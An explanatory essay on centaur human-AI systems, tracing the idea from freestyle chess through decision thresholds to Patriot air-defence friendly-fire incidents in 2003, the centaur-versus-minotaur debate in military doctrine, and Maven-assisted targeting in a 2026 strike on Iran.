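# Centaur systems: giving perception and computation to AI and ethical judgement to people

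## What a centaur system is and why work is divided this way

In a centaur system, artificial intelligence (AI) does part of a task while people direct the work and make the final decision. Typically the machine senses, sorts and calculates, and people weigh what the results mean for those affected. In a hospital, for example, software might estimate the chance that a shadow on a scan is a tumour, and a doctor and patient would decide whether a biopsy is worth its risks. The name refers to the creature of Greek myth with a human head and torso on a horse's body.

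Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, places the centaur on a scale of five positions that runs from decisions without AI to decisions without people. In a centaur, a person frames the problem, steers the work and has final authority, while AI supplies analysis, forecasts or objections. The reverse is the minotaur, named after the monster with a bull's head on a man's body. Here the machine directs, and people carry out its instructions, handle exceptions or put their names to the result. In one of Jadad's examples, a hospital's triage software sets the default order of patients and clinicians have a limited override. An organisation can slide from centaur to minotaur without deciding to, because job titles and signatures stay the same while the software settles more and more cases.

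Saghafian and Idan (2024), in *Effective Generative AI*, use "centaur" more narrowly, for a merged model in which an algorithm incorporates human intuition as it learns. They contrast it with a partnership in which person and algorithm stay separate and may not use each other's input. That partnership is the word's older meaning, which comes from chess.

### From advanced chess to the centaur

In 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes a match he played a year later in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, in which each player could consult a PC running the chess program of his choice. Kasparov called the format "Advanced Chess". A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers, but the León match ended 3–3. Kasparov thought the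 programs protected both players from tactical blunders, which cancelled his advantage in calculation and let them concentrate on strategy. A single short match is weak evidence, and he admits that the players had little time to consult their machines.

Kasparov does not use the word "centaur" in that essay. It became the name for mixed teams in the tournaments that followed. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, count eight "freestyle" events between 2005 and 2008 that admitted people, programs and centaurs, meaning teams in which person and program analysed together and the person chose the move. A centaur team consistently took first place, although the programs of the time were already stronger than any human. (American defence officials later borrowed the word for weapons that stay under human control.)

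The 2005 tournament made the idea famous because two amateurs won it. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified them as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen of New Hampshire, rated 1685 and about 1400. Some grandmasters in the field were rated 1,000 points higher. The pair used three ordinary PCs, and in the final they beat a Russian grandmaster and his even stronger colleague, who also had computers, by 2.5 to 1.5.

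They explained their method a few days later, in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). For each move they shortlisted candidates, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from what the engines agreed on. Each partner then explored different lines, and they compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They had prepared their openings at length, and they knew how each engine tended to misjudge certain kinds of position. In the decisive game of the final, they chose a queen move over the move that almost every engine ranked first, to force their opponent's queen off its square before he could advance his central pawns. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a good process could beat a strong player with a worse one.

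### What a human partner adds to an engine now

People now add very little to the choice of a single move in chess. Correspondence chess is a useful test because its rules allow engines and its players have days to think. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes winning the 32nd world correspondence championship with a score of plus two, including one win from an opponent's clerical error. The winner of the fifth championship had scored plus twelve. Edwards reports that strong events now regularly end without any wins. He shows older games in which he found moves that the engines of the time could not, but he thinks the main hope left to a human is slow manoeuvring behind fixed pawns, where small advantages take dozens of moves to have an effect. In the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023), one contributor counted 55 draws in the next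 world final by late November. Another would not have been surprised if the whole event had produced just one win, caused by a player miscopying the engine's move.

Edwards (2023) resists the conclusion that the engines do everything. In a magazine article, he attributes the draws to a "mammoth investment in human time" by grandmasters who have learnt to work with their programs. The grandmasters may put in that much time, but the draws do not show that they improved on the engines' play. To find that out, someone would have to enter unaided engines against the same opponents.

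Shoresh and Loewenstein ran a simulation that helps explain what went wrong for the human partner. They paired Maia, a neural network that imitates human players, with Leela, a network that learnt chess only by playing itself. Whenever the two chose different moves, a "manager" picked between them. When the partners were about equally strong, the better one alone took 40% of the points against a third engine. The pair took up to 50% with an expert chess engine as manager, and 54% with a manager that started with no knowledge of chess and learnt only which partner to trust in which position. When they made Leela much stronger than Maia, the gain disappeared under both managers. It remained under an "oracle", a manager with the unfair ability to simulate how the game would continue. The weaker partner therefore still had useful moves to offer, but neither realistic manager could identify them.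 Maia is only a stand-in for a person, and a real player might know more about his own strengths, though the correspondence results give little sign of it.

People can still affect the outcome without choosing the moves. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, compared the same players in conventional tournaments, centaur tournaments and engine tournaments, where people only select, tune and maintain the programs. Once engines were involved, chess skill no longer explained who won. Skill at handling engines did, and it was unrelated or even negatively related to chess skill. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, conclude more generally that when a machine is far better at a particular choice, a person who intervenes is more likely to make it worse than to improve it, but that choosing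 the tools, setting the objectives and handling exceptions can remain worthwhile.

### Dividing a job between people and machines

Engineers had been asking which parts of a job should go to a person and which to a machine, a question they call function allocation, for half a century before the freestyle tournaments. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (Baber, Waterson and colleagues, 2024) traces the question to a 1951 report on air-traffic control, in which the psychologist Paul Fitts and his co-authors compared the abilities of people and machines. Fitts's group listed people as better at detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement, and machines as better at speed, force, repetition and computation.

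Perception has since moved from the human side of Fitts's list to the machine side. A centaur system in a hospital gives the machine the task of finding a faint pattern in an image, which Fitts reserved for people. Any division of labour based on who does what better therefore needs checking again whenever the machines improve. Baber and colleagues also report a deeper criticism, made by Dekker and Woods in 2002, that allocation has to go beyond "who does what" and consider how the parties cooperate. When a machine takes over detection, the person takes on the new task of supervising it.

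Supervision comes in two forms. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. They differ most when the person does nothing, through distraction, doubt or lack of time: in the loop, nothing happens, and on the loop, the action goes ahead. (Jadad uses "in the loop" more loosely, for any party that takes part in the work, so that his minotaur has humans in the loop as well.)

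Neither form works if the supervisor stops checking. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a person to act on a false alarm, or to overlook a problem because no alarm sounded. Some of this bias is a reasonable response to a reliable tool. If a system is wrong once in 200 outputs, someone who approves everything will be right 99.5% of the time, and someone who checks carefully may go days without finding an error. Baber and colleagues write that people who rely too much on automated partners attend less to detail and fail to identify risks. An approval step can then remain in the procedure after it has stopped having any effect, and Jadad calls such oversight ceremonial.

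### Prediction and judgement

The rules of chess fix the value of a win, a draw and a loss. A person working with an engine could therefore only help predict which move leads to which result, and engines became better at that. Most serious decisions also involve disagreement about what a good result is. Doctors, social workers and soldiers, for example, have to decide how bad each possible mistake would be.

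Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, build an economic model around this difference. They begin with the textbook account of a decision, in which someone chooses an action x without knowing the state of the world, θ. Every combination of action and state has a payoff, u(x, θ). A prediction supplies a probability for each possible θ, and the best action is the one with the highest average payoff under those probabilities. In the textbook account, u is known, but Agrawal and colleagues assume that somebody has to work it out state by state, which takes time and effort. They call this work judgement.

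Credit-card fraud is a simple example. A bank would have an easy choice if it knew for certain whether a payment was honest. When it is unsure, it also needs to know how bad it would be to turn away an honest customer and how bad it would be to pay a thief, and a fraud score contains neither figure. In radiology, software might report that a mass in the liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Someone still has to judge how good or bad it would be to do a biopsy, or to do nothing, in each of the three cases.

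A small version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how the two depend on each other. A safe action always yields 0. A risky action yields 100 or −200, depending on the state. There are two states, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Until the decision-maker has thought a state through, the risky action is equally likely to yield 100 or −200 in that state.

- With neither prediction nor judgement, the risky action averages −50, so the decision-maker plays safe and gets 0.
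- A perfect prediction alone changes nothing. She knows which state she is in, but the risky action still averages −50 there, and she still gets 0.
- Judgement alone is worth 25. One time in four the risky action turns out to pay in both states, and she can take it without knowing which of them holds. Otherwise she plays safe.
- With both she gets 50, because she takes the risky action exactly when it pays.

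In this example, which ignores the effort of thinking, prediction adds 25 with judgement and nothing without it. Agrawal and colleagues also conclude, more generally, that prediction and judgement make each other more valuable, as long as judgement is not too difficult.

The model assigns judgement to people by assumption. In a 2018 footnote, the economists write that "we assume that only humans can do judgment", because an AI had no way, beyond rudimentary experiments in closed settings, to work out a utility function that resides with humans. That reason is weaker now. Saghafian and Idan describe how developers train language models on human feedback, so that people's preferences shape the model itself. Such a model can estimate how people would value an outcome, and to that extent judgement becomes something to predict. Even an accurate estimate, however, leaves open whether it ought to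 settle the matter.

### The decision threshold

When there are only two actions and two states, judgement comes down to two costs. Let p be the probability, according to the machine, that some condition is present, such as a tumour. Acting when it is absent is a false alarm, with cost c_FP (for "false positive"). Failing to act when it is present is a miss, with cost c_FN ("false negative"). Both costs are measured against the right action in the same state, so a correct decision costs nothing. On average, then:

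cost of acting = (1 − p) × c_FP

cost of not acting = p × c_FN

Acting is better when (1 − p) × c_FP is smaller than p × c_FN. Moving the terms with p to one side gives c_FP < p × (c_FP + c_FN), and therefore the rule:

act when p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, a standard result of decision theory. It depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is k times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + k).

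Suppose a patient has p = 10%. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the doctor should not act. With a false alarm counted as 1 unit of harm, acting causes 0.9 units on average and waiting causes 0.1. If a miss is 20 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold drops to 1/21, or 4.8%. Acting still causes 0.9 units on average, but waiting now causes 2, so the doctor should act, even though the scan and the software's estimate are the same.

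| How many times worse a miss is than a false alarm | Threshold | Decision at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | do not act |
| 4 | 20% | do not act |
| 9 | 10% | no difference |
| 20 | 4.8% | act |
| 99 | 1% | act |

The rule also works backwards, so a threshold t implies that a miss is (1 − t) / t times as bad as a false alarm. A company that sells a tool with the threshold at 50% has therefore treated the two mistakes as equally bad, whether or not anyone there thought about it. If the hospital that buys the tool believes a miss is 20 times worse, it should want every patient with a probability above about 4.8% to be flagged, but the tool doesn't flag those between 4.8% and 50%. Among a thousand patients at 10%, about a hundred have the disease, and the software flags none of the thousand. The doctor makes the final decision only on flagged cases, and so has no say in these.

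Whoever sets the threshold therefore makes part of the ethical judgement. That may be an engineer, a purchasing department, or a manager who bases it on how many flags the staff can get through in a day, in which case the staffing budget determines how much weight a missed tumour gets. A tool that displays p and lets the user choose the threshold leaves more of the judgement with the user, who then has more cases to read. Even when the ratio is chosen openly, the formula adds up harms to different people without accounting for whether that is fair.

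### Why keep a person at all

People who defend the human role tend to run three arguments together, and different evidence bears on each.

The most common argument is that people decide better than machines, or that a person and a machine decide better together. A trial can test this claim. Ciancarini and Pareschi point out that the team has to beat both the person alone and the machine alone, a result known as complementarity. Showing that a doctor does better with software than without it is not enough, because the software might do better still without the doctor. Centaur chess teams passed this test in 2005 but seem to fail it now, at least in choosing moves. Experiments in other fields have given mixed results. Because the result can change over time, anyone who relies on this argument has to keep testing it.

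Some decisions may be legitimate only if a person makes them, even when an algorithm would be more accurate. Jadad mentions, for example, a senior clinician who discusses irreversible options with a cancer patient, and a chief executive who decides to close a plant and faces its workers. But if the person decides worse than an algorithm would, someone has to bear the extra errors, and they may not have agreed to have a human decide.

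Someone also has to answer for the decision by explaining it, putting it right and accepting a penalty if it was negligent. Nobody can dismiss a program or put it on trial. But people can fairly answer only for what they could control, and control takes time, information and the power to refuse. Jadad observes that teams in high-liability work sometimes hide an AI-led process behind a human sign-off sheet. The person who signs is then a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over it.

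These arguments lead to different designs, so it matters which one an organisation has in mind. An organisation that cares only about better decisions should remove the person wherever trials show no gain from including one. An official who never sees individual cases might provide enough answerability by setting the threshold, auditing the results and having the power to switch the system off. But that official would do nothing for a patient who thinks a person should have considered her case.

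### Retraining models and retraining people

The machine's half and the human half of a centaur system both go out of date, and they have to be updated in different ways. Suppose the patients change, and only 3% of those the software scores at 10% now have the disease. A hospital with a treatment threshold of 4.8% will treat all of them and should treat none. Retraining the model, which means fitting it to new data, can make its probabilities accurate again. It doesn't update the threshold, which people have to change when a treatment becomes safer or when they come to see a harm differently, even if every probability is accurate.

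Retraining people means teaching them how the machine fails, when to overrule it and how to do the work without it, to avoid losing that skill (deskilling). Krakowski and colleagues' study of chess players suggests that expertise in the old job does not guarantee skill at working with a machine. Knowledge of a particular machine also goes out of date quickly. Cramton and Stephen won partly because they knew how Shredder 8 and Fritz 8 tended to play, and some of that knowledge would have been wrong for a new version of either program. People therefore need more training each time the model they work with is updated.

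Jadad hopes that the two kinds of learning can support each other. If a manager keeps overruling a system in one class of cases, the system's thresholds can adjust, and the manager can refine the rules of thumb used to judge its outputs. But an override can mean either that the probability was wrong or that the person weighs the harm differently, and a model that learns from overrides alone can't distinguish the two. Unless people record their reasons, retraining will mix their values into the system's estimates, and the next user will mistake those values for facts.

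## Patriot air defence and the centaur idea in military doctrine

The Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, divided work between software and a crew long before military writers called such an arrangement a centaur. A typical battery has a radar, an engagement control station and several launchers, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. The radar detects an object, and the software classifies it as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars). The crew in the control station should then consider what it knows from other sources, such as where friendly aircraft are flying, and decide whether to fire.

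A switch sets how the crew controls firing. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that in semi-automatic mode the system cannot fire until an operator authorises it, which puts the human in the loop. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which puts the human on the loop. In both modes the operator can still abort a missile in flight.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an older system built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where it can mistake many more things for a missile. Hawley's early studies suggested that the automatic mode could not handle unusual or ambiguous cases reliably enough to be used against aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. But ballistic missiles arrive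 too fast for a person to manage every step, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army came out of the war with great faith in the mode.

### The friendly-fire incidents of 2003

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out what followed. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared on its screen for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically with a code, and got no reply. The rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they had about one minute to decide. They fired and killed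 both airmen. (The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from classification to destruction, but that includes the missile's flight.)

The software had compared the Tornado's flight path with criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The lack of an IFF reply was one of those criteria, so the crew's query largely repeated a test the software had already applied. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery did not have it loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and had no view of the wider airspace.

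The crew could have waited, and the inquiry thought the software would probably then have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and if the target had been a real missile, waiting might have killed them.

A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* dates the incident to 24 March.

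After the Tornado's loss, commanders added a human check. Hawley reports that units stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. The check failed on 2 April, when a Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to a command centre as two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier past Karbala. According to the official account in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the centre designated one jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered a launch.

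Hawley gives a different account of the last step. The tactical director at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. He did not know, or forgot under pressure, that the batteries were in automatic mode, where a ready launcher would fire at once. The inquiry's wording, as reported in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, fits Hawley's account better. It describes the centre ordering the battery "to launch status", in breach of procedure, and two missiles being launched.

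There was no Iraqi missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. Jeffrey Ding explains in *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, that Patriot radars working close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce false trajectories, known as ghost tracks. The second report therefore probably had the same cause as the first, though it looked like independent confirmation. Two observers who each make a mistake one time in 100, independently, will both be wrong one time in 10,000, but if the same interference misleads both, the second report adds no evidence. One of the interceptors, searching for a ballistic missile with its own seeker, found the jet instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, radioed that he saw two launches, and UPI (2003) reports that he was dead six seconds later.

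An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Judging by White's radio call, the director would have had only seconds to notice the mistake and act. Hawley calls the board's reasoning hindsight bias, since both crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. US Central Command, which ran the war, decided against disciplinary action. It had also found no negligence in the Tornado case, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crews did not become a moral crumple zone, though the tactical director came close.

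### Why rare errors mattered so much

Patriot rarely shot down friendly aircraft relative to the number of flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days of war, so the two mistaken shootdowns come to about one in 20,000. But Patriots had only nine enemy ballistic missiles to engage in the same period, and friendly flights outnumbered those missiles by more than 4,000 to one. *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, 2011), an article in Armed Forces Journal, counts 11 targets that US batteries fired on, two of which (18%) were friendly.

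The average also obscures a difference between types of target. All nine genuine targets were ballistic missiles, so the only target that a US battery engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case proves little, but a crew that had learnt to trust all classifications equally would have been slow to suspect that one type deserved more doubt.

The board judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success, with eight of the nine interceptions confirmed and the ninth probable. It thought a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system, but that such a system was poorly suited to airspace full of allied aircraft. The decision threshold from the previous section helps to explain why. When few missiles are in the air, the same radar picture is much less likely to show one. Software and drills designed for a mass attack will therefore lead to firing at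 probabilities that are too low for a quiet night in Kuwait, even if everyone agrees on how bad each mistake would be.

### Why a person who only watches is slow to step in

In 2004 Michael Vane, the general responsible for Army air defence, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that nobody should expect them to. People are bad at watching a display when nothing unusual happens, and after a long run of correct results they start to skip checks. When something goes wrong, they have not been following events closely enough to understand the situation, so they spend the little time they have working it out. Over time they also lose the ability to do the job by hand, a problem since seen among doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI.

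The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described this trap in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial process control. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, she observed, and then leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. They also ask the operator to check that the automation is working, although they installed it because it was better at the job than the operator. When it fails, the operator has to take over in unusual conditions with skills that have faded from disuse. Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which need a person least often, may need the most spending on training, because operators no longer learn from ordinary work.

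After 1991, Hawley writes, the Army did the opposite, reducing both the experience of Patriot crews and their training. Courses concentrated on certifying people for duty through rote drills, which crews passed by completing the steps. He argues that a crew trained this way makes the system fully automatic in practice, whichever mode is selected. He had warned of such problems in a 1992 paper, and a technical specialist on the Army's inquiry later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

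Ding puts more weight on the people who bought and built the software. Patriot's developers fixed the requirements first and did not seek soldiers' feedback until the design was nearly complete, when changes were slow and expensive. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or covered it in operators' training. Ding doubts that more experienced crews could have prevented much, given how little time and information they had.

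The two shootdowns differ on this point. An expert in the control station of the battery that shot down the Tornado would have seen the same symbol, with no reply from the aircraft, and could have done little except risk waiting. In the Karbala shootdown, however, a director who had the batteries' operating mode firmly in mind would not have given that order. Hawley accepts much of Ding's argument and lists the same one-way development process among the causes.

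### What retraining the crews would take

Hawley wanted the Army to train for expertise, meaning the ability to question what the screen shows and reason about situations that no drill covers. His team recommended deliberate practice, in which trainees work repeatedly on hard cases with expert instructors. They tried it with soldiers from an operational unit and reported good results. Units could soon buy more equipment, but the Army largely ignored the teaching method. It also kept moving people to new posts, although research on expertise suggests that an operator needs several years of full-time work just to become competent.

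A new setting called Weapon Safe required an operator's explicit consent before the system could engage a track. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to the course and taught trainees how to question a classification. To the team's mild surprise, operators with more control had more to learn, because each change to the equipment also changed the tactics. But according to Hawley, courses were not much longer by 2017, and crews still made similar mistakes in tests of new software whenever events departed from the script.

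Other air defence crews have the same problem. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The Navy attributed this partly to a lack of joint training between the ship and the rest of its group, according to a summary reported in Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*.

A stricter human check can make a defence too slow to use. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get it, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. Hawley notes that, luckily, no more missiles came.

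### Scharre's case for centaur warfighting

Paul Scharre, a former US Army infantryman who led the drafting of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, brought the centaur idea from chess into military debate. He argued in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (2015) that machines are faster and more precise than people but fail badly outside the conditions they were built for, while people adapt. He concluded that the two together would think better than either alone.

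Scharre developed the idea in a 2016 article, *Centaur Warfighting*. One of his examples is C-RAM, a radar-guided Gatling gun that shoots down incoming rockets, shells and mortar rounds. As Sparrow and Henschke (2023) summarise the case in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, the gun can find and destroy targets by itself, but American doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. Scharre recommended copying this arrangement wherever possible, though he accepted that faster combat might move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

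The 2016 article also separates three roles that a person can have in the use of a weapon:

- An essential operator does something without which the weapon cannot complete the attack.
- A moral agent judges whether force is appropriate, for instance whether a target is worth the danger to civilians nearby.
- A fail-safe steps in when the weapon malfunctions, or when circumstances change and the attack should no longer go ahead.

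A Patriot crew is not an essential operator in the technical sense. In semi-automatic mode, the system waits for the crew's consent only because its designers built it to, and the crew could not itself handle the details of an engagement against ballistic missiles.

The Patriot crews of 2003 had few ethical decisions to make. Everyone agreed that they should shoot down incoming missiles and spare friendly aircraft, and the rules of engagement had settled this in advance. (Operators of Maven, which helps select targets on the ground, may have more to weigh.) The remaining ethical question was how much doubt to accept before firing. The programmers and the Army had already mostly settled it through broad classification criteria and drills, and the crew that shot down the Tornado received the result as a symbol on a screen. Although perception and judgement were nominally separate, the classification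 already included much of the judgement.

That left the role of fail-safe, which was the reason for having a crew. To fill it, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed information from a source other than the software, enough time to use it, and training that encouraged doubt. They had a minute, and little independent information or training of that kind. The director in the Karbala incident could at least hold fire, because the launchers were on standby, but he gave up that power by accident.

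### The minotaur objection

The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke expect machines to end up in charge of many military teams. Software is already good at planning, combining data from many sensors and ranking targets, while robots are still poor at moving through mud, clearing a building or loading ammunition. An army that automates whatever it can will therefore automate command functions first and leave the physical work to people. Amazon's warehouses already operate this way. Software assigns workers items to fetch and directs them to the right location. Workers could not find the goods without it, because goods are stored wherever that saves time. A gun crew that loads and repairs weapons while a computer aims them would be in a similar position.

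An army could end up with machines directing its soldiers without ever deciding to. Soldiers whose headsets mark threats may at first treat the marks as advice. But once the system is usually right, a soldier who ignores it endangers everyone nearby, and the advice starts to work like an order. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that C-RAM is already a minotaur, because its operators are unlikely to contradict it. Testing that suspicion would take records of how often operators refuse to fire and how often they are right to.

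Scharre argued that machines lack the moral judgement to choose targets. Sparrow and Henschke answer that the context sometimes makes the choice easy. If every enemy submarine in an area is a legitimate target, the machine only has to recognise submarines. This is a good reply, but it assumes somebody has already decided that every submarine there is a legitimate target. Sparrow and Henschke also accept that a minotaur squad could serve under human officers, so whether a team counts as a centaur depends on whether one counts the officers as part of it.

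They also think that commanders may sometimes have a duty to put the machine in charge. If it identifies targets faster and kills fewer friendly troops by mistake, insisting on a human decision leads to more deaths. Patriot is an awkward example for them because its software started both fatal mistakes. Yet a system with a shared picture of the whole airspace might have recognised the Tornado when the people in the control station could not. The duty depends on how often a particular system errs in the conditions where an army uses it. They also consider a Kantian objection to the minotaur, that a machine commander would treat soldiers merely as tools. They reply that human generals send soldiers to their deaths too, but admit to a lingering sense that giving a machine that authority would be wrong.

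Scharre and Sparrow debated the subject on the U.S. Army War College's podcast *AI* (2023). Scharre called Sparrow's minotaur a compelling image and largely agreed with him about the technology. He also gave up the chess analogy as a claim about performance, saying "The human just gets in the way." He mentioned Kasparov's later idea of a shepherd, who picks the right program for a job and leaves it to work. But he insisted that societies choose how to use a technology, and that there may be tasks machines should not do even if they can. He said decisions about the use of force are the essence of the military profession. He admitted this is hard to maintain in war, because a country that falls behind could cease to exist.

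Scharre's case thus rests less on better results and more on responsibility than it did in 2015. Proof that machines shoot more accurately would not refute it, but he would then have to say how many extra deaths he would accept to keep the decision human. Sparrow firmly opposed letting a machine decide to start a war. He also doubted that human generals could later take command back from machines, because they would have lost the skill.

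### The burden on the operator

Keeping a person responsible can harm that person. In *Conscientious Centaurs* (2025), Jonathan Alexander, a US Navy officer, discusses moral injury, the damage to someone's conscience from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. Some writers expect autonomous weapons to spare soldiers this, because the machine would do the killing. Scharre has raised that possibility too, but he holds that "someone should bear the moral burden of war". Alexander thinks operators may well bear that burden whether or not they made the decision.

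Alexander mainly argues that operator and weapon become enmeshed, so that the operator feels responsible for what the weapon does. He starts from the French philosopher Bruno Latour's view that a person and a tool pursuing a goal together form a single "collective". He points out that a Marine cannot control a bullet after firing it but still feels morally responsible for where it lands. Soldiers also grow attached to machines. Bomb-disposal troops in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their robots names, sometimes held funerals for them, and in rare cases risked their own lives to protect them.

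Alexander adds a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people should excuse the driver, but they would find it strange if he felt nothing. An operator whose weapon kills the wrong people may likewise blame himself for a choice that was not fully his.

The evidence so far is indirect. Studies have found mental-health problems about as common among drone crews as among pilots who fly in the aircraft, and some have found them more common. Distance alone evidently doesn't protect people. But drone crews take part in every stage of an attack, and a psychiatric diagnosis is not the same as moral injury, so these studies cannot show what happens to people who had only partial control. Alexander presents his argument as a theoretical exploration and calls for research. In the meantime, he recommends more ethics training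 for operators and a role for chaplains and mental-health specialists in weapons policy.

The Patriot crews of 2003 were in much the same position as Williams's driver. They followed their training, and three allied airmen died. An official finding that they were not negligent protects them from punishment, but it may do little to relieve their guilt. An operator with the time and information to refuse an engagement runs the same risk of guilt but can at least prevent some deaths, which the crew that shot down the Tornado had very little chance to do.

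## Target selection with Maven and the Minab school strike

People deciding whether to bomb a building usually have far more time than a Patriot crew facing a missile. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The US military had had years to find out what stood on the site. American staff were using the Maven Smart System, targeting software from the US company Palantir, to plan attacks. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the system helped the US and Israel strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

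### From sensor data to a strike

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to train software to spot people and vehicles in drone footage. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, recounts how Google, an early technology partner, left in 2018 after protests over its involvement, and Palantir stepped in. The present system shows such detections on one screen alongside data from many other sources. Between the raw data and a strike, it does roughly the following:

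1. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield.
2. Computer vision models mark objects in the images, and language models such as Anthropic's Claude summarise relevant documents.
3. It suggests possible targets and helps staff rank them.
4. For each target, it identifies the best-placed unit and proposes a plan of attack, including the munition and the direction of approach.

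The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the combined picture and the attack plans at a Palantir conference in March 2026. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) provides the details about target suggestions and language models, and reports that planners can now do in minutes what used to take hours or days.

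On paper, Maven is part of a centaur system, because people work at both ends of the process. Long before a war, intelligence analysts decide what a site is and enter it in a database, and military lawyers scrutinise the resulting target list. Under US doctrine, a commander then decides whether to strike and must distinguish military from civilian objects. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that target vetting, an extra check on the underlying intelligence, is optional.

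Air Force Times cites reporting from 2024 that put Maven's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Developers have had two years to improve Maven since then, and the comparison has little bearing on the Minab strike, where the known error was in a database entry.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. Under the 2023 version, designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government called it a flexible term, because no single level of judgement suits every weapon, every kind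 of warfare or every function within a weapon.

The same paper distinguishes judgement from control. A person can exercise judgement by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, without guiding it or confirming each target, so the policy does not require a human in the loop. The policy requires realistic testing, trained operators and controls they can understand. Whoever authorises an attack must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

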